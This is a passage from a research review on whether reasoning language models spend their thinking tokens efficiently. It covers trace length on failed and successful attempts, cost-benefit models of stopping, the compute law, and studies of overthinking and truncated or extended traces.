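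On H-ARC, reasoning models tended to write longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were modest, at 0.16 to 0.30. Among the four models with the most data, traces were 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations longer for wrong attempts than for right ones, while people took about as long on both. Difficulty confounds this comparison, because harder puzzles both take longer and produce more failures.

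Wang therefore used item fixed effects, which give every puzzle its own baseline, so that attempts at a puzzle are compared only with other attempts at the same puzzle. The regression was

log t = α + β·c + β_LRM·(c × LRM) + δ_agent + γ_item + ε

Here t is the time or token count, c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and LRM is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. δ_agent accounts for each agent's usual attempt length, γ_item is the puzzle's baseline, and ε is the residual. The slope β is how much longer successful human attempts are than failed ones. The key number is β_LRM, the models' slope minus the human slope.

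For H-ARC it was −0.66 log units, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. In other words, the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people. Wang also fitted people and models separately, with these results:

| Task | Human slope | Model slope | Difference in the joint fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
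| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

People's successful attempts at a puzzle lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones (a slope of +0.24), whereas the models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones (a slope of −0.27). INTUIT has the same pattern, although the human slope there is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The results for Cortes are inconsistent. In the separate fits, successful attempts are longer for both people and models, and the two slopes differ by only 0.11. In the joint fit on the 58 questions that both groups answered, the models' slope becomes −0.50 and the difference grows to 0.97. Each model made only five to eight errors, so both estimates of the models' slope are based on little data.

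The joint fit also has a weakness that affects the other tasks. It uses one baseline per question for both groups, and the human attempts largely determine that baseline because there are far more of them. If a question is hard only for models, the baseline doesn't remove the difficulty, so the models' long, wrong traces on that question make their slope look more negative. On H-ARC, the slopes differ by 0.51 when the groups are fitted separately and by 0.66 in the joint fit. A difference of 0.51 is still substantial, and the separate fits probably give the more reliable estimate.

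Another limitation, which is harder to get around, is that the data contain only one attempt per model on each item, so they can't show whether R1 writes more when it fails a given puzzle than when it solves it. The models' slope comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle. Suppose a puzzle is easy for one model, which writes little and solves it, but hard for another, which writes a lot and fails. The fixed effect treats the puzzle as equally difficult for both. The models also failed most of the H-ARC puzzles (R1 got 237 of 298 wrong, and QwQ-32B 380 of 400), so successes make up a small part of the data.

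The human data are also limited because they do not identify participants, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who rushes through an online study will fail quickly, and someone more careful will succeed slowly, even if neither judged whether more thought was worthwhile. Time spent on an ARC puzzle also includes editing the grid. When Wang controlled for the number of grid actions, the human slope fell from 0.24 to about 0.13. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Wang interprets this pattern as selective persistence, in which people abandon some attempts early and work hard on others that still fail.

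### What the failed traces contain

The content of the traces is some independent evidence that long failures are less productive. Wang compared right and wrong traces while controlling for length, model and item. Wrong H-ARC traces had 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" and "hmm", per thousand characters than right ones. On Cortes, the rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces. This repetition may be wasted effort, but it could also be how a model notices an error.

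Wrong answers also took longer than correct ones in many other tests. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors cluster among the longest responses on the hardest of three benchmarks about what other people believe, and less strongly on the two easier ones. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on the surgery exam questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. For agents that search for information, *How AI agents search* reports that correct answers generally had shorter traces, though the effect was small and absent in some agents.

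These comparisons are across questions, so they mostly reflect that hard questions take longer and are answered wrongly more often. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, also wrote more on the Cortes questions it got wrong, so reasoning training can't fully explain long wrong answers. In models that do have such training, one possible cause is that some training methods penalise each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

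### Why a sensible solver's failures are longer

In the cost-benefit model, a solver that stops when it succeeds spends longer on failed attempts than on successful ones, even if its deadline is ideal, and the gap can be large. So even if Wang's result held up perfectly, and a single model, run many times on one puzzle, wrote longer traces when it failed, we couldn't infer that the model persists when it should give up.

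Suppose a solver tries one possible rule at a time on a puzzle and can check each against the examples. Each check uses 1,000 tokens and lowers the score by 0.1, and a correct answer adds 1. The first rule it tries is right in 40% of runs, the second in 20%, the third in 10%, the fourth in 2% and the fifth in 1%. In the other 27%, the solver never finds the right rule. The table shows the results for different deadlines.

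| Deadline (tokens) | Chance of success | Average tokens used | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 60% | 1,600 | 0.44 |
| 3,000 | 70% | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 72% | 2,300 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 73% | 2,580 | 0.47 |

The best deadline is 3,000 tokens. After three failed checks, the chance that the fourth rule is right is 2% out of the remaining 30%, or about 6.7%, which is below the 10% needed to make another check worthwhile.

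With this deadline, every failed run uses 3,000 tokens, while successful runs average about 1,570. On the logarithmic scale that Wang uses, the slope is −0.74, steeper than the −0.27 for the models on H-ARC, even though this solver allocates its effort perfectly.

Another solver tries the same five rules, then rechecks them pointlessly until it has used 10,000 tokens. Its slope is −1.90, and its net benefit drops to 0.34. Both solvers' slopes are negative, so the sign doesn't distinguish good persistence from bad. The size distinguishes them only if one already knows how quickly the chance of success falls on that puzzle.

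In a yes-or-no task such as Cortes, a solver that reaches its deadline can guess. If it guesses right half the time, some of its longest runs count as successes. With the numbers above, this shrinks the slope to −0.61. The slope is still negative, so guessing alone would not explain the positive slopes in the separate Cortes fits.

The example also shows how people could get a positive slope without a better stopping rule. Suppose a solver could detect within its first 200 tokens that none of its first three rules would work. It should then give up at once, which would make its failures much shorter than its successes. Its net benefit would rise from 0.50 to about 0.58, because it would save 2,800 tokens on 30% of its runs. People who have no idea where to begin on an ARC puzzle may be in this position. If reasoning models rarely get such an early sign of failure, working to a deadline could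 be the best they can do. The difference between people and models would then come from the information each has about its chances of success rather than from poor allocation by the models.

Wang does not claim that the longer failures are irrational. People may judge whether further work is worthwhile before they know how it will turn out, so a good decision to continue can still end in failure. Wang suggests that models may treat further search as promising for longer than people do, or may have learned to favour features of long responses for their own sake. The H-ARC data fit both accounts, as well as a solver with a well-chosen deadline.

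### Randomly assigned budgets

Wang's proposed experiment with randomly assigned token budgets would show whether the extra work helps. For the puzzle above, it would recover the second column of the table, showing that a third check raises success from 60% to 70% and a fifth adds only one percentage point. The experimenter could then check where the model stops without a limit. A model that gives up around 3,000 tokens is persisting usefully, even though 30% of its runs end in long failures. One that goes on to 10,000 is wasting tokens, and one that gives up at 1,000 is underthinking.

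The average gain across all runs can mislead, because a bigger budget makes no difference to runs that have already finished. In the example, raising the limit from 3,000 to 4,000 tokens adds two points overall, but only 30% of the runs use any of the extra tokens. The relevant figure for stopping decisions is the gain among the unfinished runs. If the model isn't told its budget, the budget can't affect a run before the cutoff. The experimenter can therefore measure this gain fairly by stopping a random subset of the runs still going at 3,000 tokens, letting the others continue, and comparing the two groups. Comparing runs that the model ended early with runs that it prolonged would bring back the problem in Wang's data.

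Carlon and colleagues let models reason without telling them about any limit, cut off the traces at various lengths, and recorded which answer each model favoured at each cutoff. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 50.4% on MMLU-Pro with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. With no cutoff it scored 76.8%. Most of the gain came in the first 2,048 tokens, and reasoning beyond 8,192 tokens added about one correct answer per 500 questions.

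To check that the reasoning itself was responsible, Carlon and colleagues replaced the partial trace with one of equal length from a different question. Accuracy fell by about 18 points. They also found that accuracy among runs that were unfinished at each cutoff could stay flat or fall while overall accuracy rose, because only the difficult questions were left. The same kind of selection makes long traces look worse than they are.

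These curves are averages over hundreds of questions, so the model could stop too early on some questions and reason for too long on others without the curves showing it. They do show that extra reasoning can help a great deal up to a point, which the correlations with human time could not establish.

Telling a model its token budget is a poor substitute for enforcing one. When Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and stated a limit, its traces became 12% to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On the science questions, raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. A model that took the limit into account while reasoning should have responded far more. Limits set through a provider's controls can also be unreliable, so *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured the tokens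 its models actually used.

Doing this properly for a single problem takes many runs. In the worked example, the chance that a fourth check succeeds is 6.7%, and the break-even chance is 10%. To tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, an experimenter would need to watch about 220 runs continue after three checks. Only 30% of runs are still unfinished at that point, so the experimenter would have to start about 750. An easier problem would need more, because fewer of its runs would remain unfinished. Pooling problems would reduce the number of runs needed per problem, but only if their response curves are similar.

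## Whether effort follows the number of steps a problem needs

A problem that slows people down may be easy for a reasoning model, so human thinking time is only a rough guide to how much a model should write. An experimenter can instead build problems with a known number of steps and count how many tokens the model writes as that number grows.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, proposed the compute law, which makes an ideal model's effort proportional to complexity:

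C(x) = α·κ(x) + o(κ(x))

C(x) is the average number of reasoning tokens the model writes on question x. κ(x) is the question's complexity, the smallest number of elementary steps a simple, fixed computer would need to produce a valid solution. α is a constant for each model. The last term covers overheads such as introductory phrases, which matter less as problems get longer.

Researchers can rarely calculate κ, because finding the shortest solution means searching a huge number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two properties that the law implies. *Monotonicity* means that a question needing more steps never gets fewer tokens. *Additivity*, which they call compositionality, means that two unrelated questions in one prompt get as many tokens in total as they would separately.

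They also proved that, under certain conditions, the two properties together imply the law. Suppose a two-step question gets 100 tokens. By additivity, three unrelated two-step questions get 300 tokens for six steps. Two unrelated three-step questions also have six steps in total, so by monotonicity they also get 300 tokens, or 150 each. Both kinds of question therefore get 50 tokens per step.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't always use more tokens on problems that need more steps. Zhang and colleagues gave it a squaring question and a longer question that required finding a sum and then squaring it. R1 used about 300 more tokens on the squaring question and answered it correctly less often. This breaks monotonicity and is also hard to justify under a cost-benefit model. If R1 can find a sum and square it in a given number of tokens, squaring a similar number by itself shouldn't take more.

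### Why proportional effort is not generally optimal

The compute law suits a solver that carries out a known procedure. Someone adding up 50 numbers has no answer until they have added the last one, and has little left to do afterwards. The response curve therefore has a single jump at the end of the procedure, and the best amount of effort is the length of the procedure, as long as the answer is worth that much work.

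When the solver must search for a solution, the curve rises gradually and the optimal effort grows more slowly than the difficulty. The exponential curve from the worked example shows this, with a ceiling of 1, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens. If finding a solution takes 1,000 tokens on average, the solver should allow 4,600. If it takes 10,000, the solver should allow 23,000, five times as many tokens for a problem ten times as hard. If it takes 50,000, the solver should allow about 35,000, and if it takes 100,000, the solver should not start.

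Even a fixed procedure stops being worthwhile once it has enough steps. Zhang and colleagues' companion "accuracy law" assumes that every step has the same independent chance of going wrong, so the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose each step takes 100 tokens and fails 2% of the time. With 109 steps, the chance of success is 0.111 and the token penalty is 0.109, so the attempt is just worth making. With 110 steps, it isn't. A solver that weighed the penalty against its chance of success would therefore increase its effort in proportion to the number of steps up to 109, and make no attempt at longer problems.

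Psychologists make a similar prediction for people, but with a limit that the compute law lacks. Under Brehm's motivational intensity theory, which *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* summarises, effort rises with difficulty as long as success is possible and worth the effort, and falls sharply once either condition fails.

### Results for eleven models

To test monotonicity, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 seed questions, ten each in mathematics, science, language and code. Each had 30 variants, which applied the same rule once, twice and so on up to 30 times. In one language question, the model moves through a grid of letters that changes after every move. They removed seed questions whose answers followed a repeating pattern, because a model could guess those answers without applying the rule at each step.

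The additivity test used 250 pairs of questions from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each pair combined questions from two different branches of mathematics. The test compared the tokens used when the two questions were asked together with the total used when they were asked separately. The score is the average gap as a share of that total, so 0 would be perfect additivity.

| Model | Rank correlation between steps and tokens | Average gap from additivity |
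| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.875 | 0.528 |
| Thinkless-1.5B | 0.976 | 0.339 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.988 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.991 | 0.337 |
| AdaptThink-7B | 0.995 | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.988 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| Nemotron-14B | 0.993 | 0.354 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 0.967 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-80B-Next | 0.992 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.976 | 0.343 |

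The four models with R1 in their names are smaller ones trained on R1's outputs. The Gemini figures are less reliable because Google's interface returns only a summary of the trace.

Nearly every model wrote more when a problem needed more steps. The exception was the smallest R1 model. As the number of steps grew, its traces tended to get shorter on the language questions (a correlation of −0.35) and barely changed on the code questions (0.15). It wrote no trace for some code questions.

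This is good evidence that token use rises with the number of steps, but not that it rises proportionally. A rank correlation depends only on order, so a model whose token count grew with the square or the square root of the number of steps would also score 1.

More repetitions don't always make a problem more complex, either. In one of the science questions, an enzyme turns a substrate into a product, one molecule per tick. Each reaction uses up a cofactor, and one cofactor comes back every few ticks. A model can simulate this tick by tick, but the answer is just the smallest of the number of ticks, the starting amount of substrate, and the number of cofactors available by the last tick. A model that noticed this would write about as much for 30 ticks as for three, and would score badly for monotonicity even though its method is better.

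### The number of steps depends on the machine

Zhang and colleagues define a problem's complexity by the number of steps a simple computer needs to solve it when it does one thing at a time. A language model processes many parts of the input at once, so it may solve a problem without writing out any steps, even if the simple computer would need hundreds.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a neural network to work out which tasks need written steps. The model limits how much information can cross from one part of the text to another when the network produces a token. The paper proves that, under this limit, deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros takes a number of tokens at least proportional to the list's length. It proves the same kind of bound for finding two numbers that add up to a target in clock-style arithmetic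 and for checking whether a route connects two points in a graph. But the network can find the largest number in a list, or check whether two strings match, without writing any steps.

They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs of increasing size. On the three tasks that need written steps, its token count grew roughly linearly and its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Without reasoning, accuracy fell to chance. On the largest-number and string-matching tasks, the token count levelled off as the inputs grew. The simple computer has to read the whole list to find its largest number, so the compute law wrongly predicts steady growth there. Bounded optimality accounts for the difference better because it defines the best program for a particular machine.

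GPT-5.2 still wrote more than it needed to. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off its built-in reasoning and told it to work through each problem in exactly 200 words. It was nearly perfect on the number-matching and route-finding tasks, even at the largest size, and used far fewer tokens than it had with built-in reasoning. The length of its built-in reasoning grew at the right kind of rate but started higher than necessary, which a correlation with the number of steps would not show.

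The best length also differs between models. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning settles on longer traces for harder tasks and shorter traces for larger, more capable models in the same family. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about capability from theory. The number of steps a problem needs therefore isn't enough to determine the right amount of effort.

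### Two questions in one prompt

Every model failed the additivity test, with average gaps of 32% to 53%. Some of this is noise, since even a perfectly additive model would show a gap of about 14% if trace lengths on a question typically vary by half their average and each figure is an average of eight runs. But noise would push the gap in both directions, whereas the models used fewer tokens on most pairs than on the two questions separately. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

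A cost-benefit model can explain part of the shortfall. Suppose the reasoning model earns a reward of 1 only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly. Work on one question is then wasted whenever the other answer is wrong, so the optimal effort on each question is slightly lower. For two copies of the medium problem from the worked example, the optimal total falls from 28,900 tokens to 27,200, or about 6%. The effect is even smaller when the reasoning model nearly always gets both questions right.

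The actual drops could be far larger. The smallest R1 model always solved a question about assortments of cookies and another about the remainder of a polynomial when they were asked separately, using 2,177 and 3,547 tokens on average. When asked both together, it used 732 tokens and got both right only 25% of the time. In one example of this underthinking, it added eleven terms in a single line, got −1 instead of −10, and never checked the result.

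*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found similar behaviour in newer models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 23,090 tokens per olympiad problem when given one at a time, but 13,653 when given two together, and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%. On graduate-level science questions, pairing cut its tokens per question by 39%, but accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 89.4%. Pairing therefore removed useful reasoning on the olympiad problems and mostly unnecessary reasoning on the science questions.

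Irrelevant text can produce the same effect without a second question. Rodionov and colleagues began each prompt with a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, followed by a single olympiad problem. The average trace of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The extract changed neither the steps the problem needed nor the value of solving it. A longer prompt means each new token takes slightly more computation, but on easier problems a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened this model's traces by 18%.

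In the traces examined closely, most of the lost text would have come after the model's first answer, where it normally checks its work. Additivity may therefore fail simply because other material in the prompt makes models check less. That would count against *optimal for the user* on the olympiad problems, and it shows no sign of a model *weighing costs during the run*.

Zhang and colleagues tried to train additivity into four small models. A larger model wrote eight solutions to each question and each pair of questions. From the correct solutions, the researchers picked one trace for each question and one for the pair, so that the pair's trace was as close as possible in length to the other two combined. After the models were trained on these traces, their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points. Control models trained on randomly chosen correct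 traces also improved, but by 1.2 to 3.1 points less. After training on the selected traces, the smallest R1 model used 4,300 tokens on the cookie and polynomial pair and got both answers right 87.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues credit the extra gain to additivity, but length is another possible explanation. Models usually spend too few tokens on pairs of questions, so choosing traces whose lengths add up tends to favour long traces for pairs and short ones for single questions. The benchmarks consisted of single questions, and the researchers cut off every response at 10,240 tokens, so a model that had learned to write less on single questions would finish more often. Training a control model on traces of the same lengths, but without the matching, could separate the two explanations.

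### Mazes unlike the training data

A model can also match its effort to the number of steps by copying a procedure it has seen many times. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a trace of how A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, had solved it. The trace lists every square A* considered or explored, so the researchers knew exactly how long it should be for any maze.

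On new mazes from the same generator, the network found a valid route 80% of the time, and its trace lengths roughly followed those of A*. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a generator with a different style. The network solved five of 100 grids with no walls at all, where a person could see a route at once. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

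Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. Their experiment shows that a correlation between length and difficulty can arise this way. It is weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models, because the network learned only by imitation, with no reward for solving mazes and no general language training. The network also could no longer solve the problem on open grids, so its long traces there were part of a broader failure.

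This result is consistent with bounded optimality, which judges a program by its average performance in a given environment. If that environment contains only one style of maze, behaviour on open grids doesn't affect the score. But this also makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because users bring problems that the training data did not cover. This network evidently had no protection against unfamiliar problems, though a model that could judge from its progress whether to continue would have some.

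Larger models don't always adjust their effort to difficulty either, and accuracy doesn't always suffer. *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark for matching maps with street-level photographs, measures difficulty by how long people take. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on the harder items. After training on the task, a Qwen model smaller than Gemini was more accurate than before, but it wrote almost the same amount at every difficulty level.

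### Choosing a method

Token counts also don't show how a model chose to solve a problem, which is a more basic decision. A model may be saving effort by switching to a quicker method as problems grow, even if its traces get longer. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) studied this choice in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, using a task they call variable attribution.

The task resembles a puzzle with switches and a lamp. The solver sees which switches were on in each trial and whether the lamp lit up. It knows that exactly two switches control the lamp and what the rule is (for example, that both must be on), and must find which two. One method is to test one pair of switches at a time against every trial. The other is to go through the trials one at a time and eliminate all the pairs each one rules out. The first method requires little memory, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 with three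 switches to 120 with sixteen.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 of these problems, with three to sixteen variables and ten logical rules. They gave the problems to DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen3 reasoning model, and a version of each without reasoning training. Another language model, Kimi K2, labelled the method used in each response.

With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs, but they used elimination more often as the number of variables grew. The length of R1's responses grew roughly linearly with the number of variables, far more slowly than the number of pairs. The main exceptions were XOR, where the lamp lights when exactly one of the two switches is on, and its opposite, XNOR. Under these two rules, the DeepSeek models used elimination less often than under other rules, and the Qwen models almost never used it.

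Hu and colleagues conclude that "resource rationality is an emergent property of inference-time scaling itself", meaning that models learn to economise on computation just by reasoning at length, without any penalty for computation in the reward. But there is little evidence that the shift in method comes from weighing accuracy against computation.

The numbers of variables and trials predict the choice of method only modestly. The best statistical model had a pseudo R² of 0.160, where 0 means no better than assuming the same rate of elimination everywhere and 1 means perfect prediction. A model using only the number of possible pairs reached 0.147. Adding the number of trials raised the fit by only 0.013, although that number should matter to a solver that weighs what each new trial adds against the work of using it. Including the logical rule, which clearly affected the choice, might have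 improved the fit.

The labels add more uncertainty. Kimi K2's labels matched human labels on 86 of 100 examples. Random mistakes would make a real pattern look weaker than it is. But if Kimi K2 was more likely to label long responses as elimination, its mistakes could produce part of the shift, because problems with more variables get longer responses.

The biggest gap is that Hu and colleagues didn't measure how much effort either method takes. A simple count also suggests that each trial rules out more pairs under XOR, which contradicts their explanation of the XOR exception. They argue that each trial rules out fewer pairs, so elimination isn't worth the effort. Suppose eight of sixteen switches are on. If both controlling switches must be on, a lit lamp leaves 28 possible pairs and an unlit lamp leaves 92. Under XOR, a lit lamp leaves 64 and an unlit lamp leaves 56. If all 120 pairs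 are equally likely at the start, an average of about 77 remain under the first rule and 60 under XOR.

Testing may still be the better method under XOR, for other reasons. Under the first rule, a lit lamp lets the solver discard all eight switches that were off, whereas under XOR it has to keep track of pairs. XOR also makes testing easier. Once the solver picks a switch, that switch's record and the lamp's record determine the partner's record, so the solver can look for a partner for each of the sixteen switches instead of checking 120 pairs. An experimenter could instruct a model to use each method on the same problems and compare tokens and accuracy.

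The shift also need not come from reasoning training, since the versions without it showed a similar shift. The models may have learned this from human writing, in which people try a few options one by one but narrow down a long list. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that longer traces may reflect limits on how well a network keeps track of intermediate results, rather than a deliberate allocation of effort.

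Rewarding only correct answers can also favour shorter methods. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one of every thousand pair checks. Checking 3 pairs then goes wrong about 0.3% of the time, and checking 120 goes wrong about 11%. Training that rewards only accuracy would therefore push the model towards a method with fewer steps on the large problem, even without a penalty for using tokens. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at a certain trace length across a range of tasks and models, which fits the idea that extra steps can reduce accuracy.

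On this account, a model that is optimal for its training reward should save effort where extra work could lead to a wrong answer, but need not where extra work is harmless. That would be consistent with R1 choosing a quicker method for sixteen variables while writing at length about simple prompts. R1 was nearly always right on the variable attribution task, but it isn't known whether it would have been as accurate if it had tested every pair. If it would have been, R1 saved tokens by switching methods even though its training reward provided no incentive to do so, and the case for emergent resource rationality would be much stronger.

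## Continuing to think after the answer is found

A quicker method saves effort only if the model stops once it has an answer, and reasoning models often continue. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this. When asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", models of the o1 type used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional language models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 within 39 tokens, then wrote more than 800 further tokens, solving the sum 13 times in all. It counted objects, checked by subtraction, and redid the sum in binary and Roman numerals.

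QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 also repeated themselves on school and competition mathematics. When a response contained the right answer, its first solution was right more than 92% of the time. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the easier competition problems and 3.9 on the harder ones, although it used more tokens on the harder ones.

The repetition was more useful than it looks from the 92% figure. In the remaining cases, a later solution was the first correct one, and the model couldn't be sure in advance which cases those were. On a set of elementary-school word problems, QwQ wrote about 455 tokens after its first solution. If every thousand tokens counts as a loss of 0.01, as in the worked example, those tokens are worthwhile if they raise the chance of success by half a percentage point. Extra checks could plausibly do that for some word problems, but not for 2 + 3.

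### Simple questions and the price of a token

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on 1,327 general questions and 133 easy mathematics problems. They kept a general question only if a conventional model, Llama 4 Maverick, got it right eight times out of eight. One question asks for the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. These are some of the results, with the accuracy of the same model in its non-reasoning mode where it has one:

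| Model | Reasoning tokens per question | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 154 | 97.1% | |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,632 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7% | |

The benchmark's overthinking score is the share of questions a model answers correctly within t tokens, averaged over every t from 0 to 1,000. A correct answer therefore gets full credit with no reasoning, half credit at 500 tokens, and none from 1,000 tokens up. Qwen3-8B scores 95.8% without reasoning and 16.3% with it.

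But that scoring gives a thousand tokens the same weight as a correct answer, a hundred times their weight in the worked example. At the lower weight, Qwen3-8B's reasoning had to add 1.6 percentage points of accuracy per question to be worthwhile, and it narrowly passed by adding 2.2. Qwen3-235B's reasoning had to add about the same amount and fell slightly short at 1.4. The benchmark shows that these models write a lot on easy questions. Whether they write too much depends on the weight given to tokens and on whether a shorter trace would have done as well.

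When Aggarwal and colleagues told the Qwen3 models not to overthink, the models used 23% fewer tokens on the easy questions and their average accuracy stayed at 96.7%. The extra tokens they had been using were therefore wasted if using a token carries any penalty at all.

Trace length also varied with features that had little to do with difficulty. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the traces by about 42 tokens. Questions with numerical answers also had longer traces, even when the number was a simple fact. The models seem to have learned to associate a question's form with a usual trace length. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they weigh during the run whether more reasoning is worthwhile.

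Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, define overthinking as continuing after the marginal return has dropped below a chosen threshold. They compared 14 models and found that reasoning took five to twenty times longer on simple tasks, with little or no gain in accuracy. On the somewhat harder problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 75% to 92%. They still class about 80% of the extra text there as waste, because it went to questions the model could answer without reasoning. That judgement relies on knowing afterwards which questions those were. A model that can't tell them apart in advance has to decide for all the questions together, and under the worked example's trade-off between tokens and accuracy, a gain of 17 points is well worth roughly 1,200 extra tokens.

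### Cutting traces short

Carlon and colleagues' method of asking for an answer at each cutoff can also show when a model first reaches its final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) used this method on five models and five benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model's answer at a cutoff first matched its final one.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, made a more detailed measurement with six models. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut to get a response curve for each trace. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the point of highest accuracy. Most of these later steps changed nothing, but accuracy at the end was 9.0 percentage points below the peak.

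Some of the 9-point drop probably comes from picking the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% at all 32 cuts of a trace, which is about the average number of cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will typically show about 75%, so accuracy will seem to fall 25 points from its peak although nothing has changed. The effect is largest when the model's answers vary most, and disappears when it gives the same answer every time. This may partly explain why the drop was 17.0 points on graduate-level science questions and only 1.8 on MATH500, even though more of the MATH500 tokens came after the peak.

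Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured harmful overthinking separately from wasteful overthinking. They cut traces at every line break and appended the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to make the model answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 solved 58.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it finished reasoning on its own. Stopping each trace at the first cut that gave a right answer raised this to 91.7%. On graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9%.

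Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, because it needs the answer key. It also counts lucky guesses. The average AIME trace had about 370 steps, so the model had hundreds of chances to hit the right answer once. On a question with four options, someone who guessed independently at ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that on their image-based benchmarks, models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what luck alone would produce. But this doesn't show how much of the 33-point gap on the AIME is due to luck.

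They also tried stopping the model once its trial answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that needs no answer key. Traces on the image-based benchmarks became about half as long, but a stable answer was a poor sign that the reasoning was finished. Average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of cases in which the model found the right answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

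### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended the traces of three small models trained on R1's outputs beyond their natural end. Whenever a model produced the end marker, they replaced it with the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They repeated this many times. In the case they highlight, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

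The experimenters set these lengths, so the result shows how accuracy varies with the length of thinking, but not how long the model would think by itself. Accuracy rose by about seven percentage points per thousand tokens before the peak and fell by a little over one point per thousand after it. Past the peak, continuing isn't worthwhile however valuable a correct answer is, even if tokens are free. On such a curve, a model that stops by itself near 1,100 tokens is allocating effort well, however badly it does when forced to continue.

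Ghosal and colleagues attribute the curve to the model's answers becoming more varied as its traces grew longer. If a model's usual answer is wrong, more variety gives it some chance of reaching the right one. With still more variety, most answers are wrong again. They call the early improvement an illusion because the model has not become better at reasoning. A user who wants a correct answer still benefits, though extending the trace may be an inefficient way to get one. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, taking a majority vote over several separate traces gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending a single trace.

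Inserting "Wait" may itself cause some of the drop in accuracy. In ordinary traces, the word often comes just before a correction, so it may act as a cue that the previous answer was wrong. Without such insertions, accuracy can level off instead of falling, as it did for Qwen3-14B in Carlon and colleagues' experiment.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used the same technique with two larger models, at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from the R1 family rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. As the cost-benefit model predicts, the best budget depended on difficulty, ranging from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest MATH-500 problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

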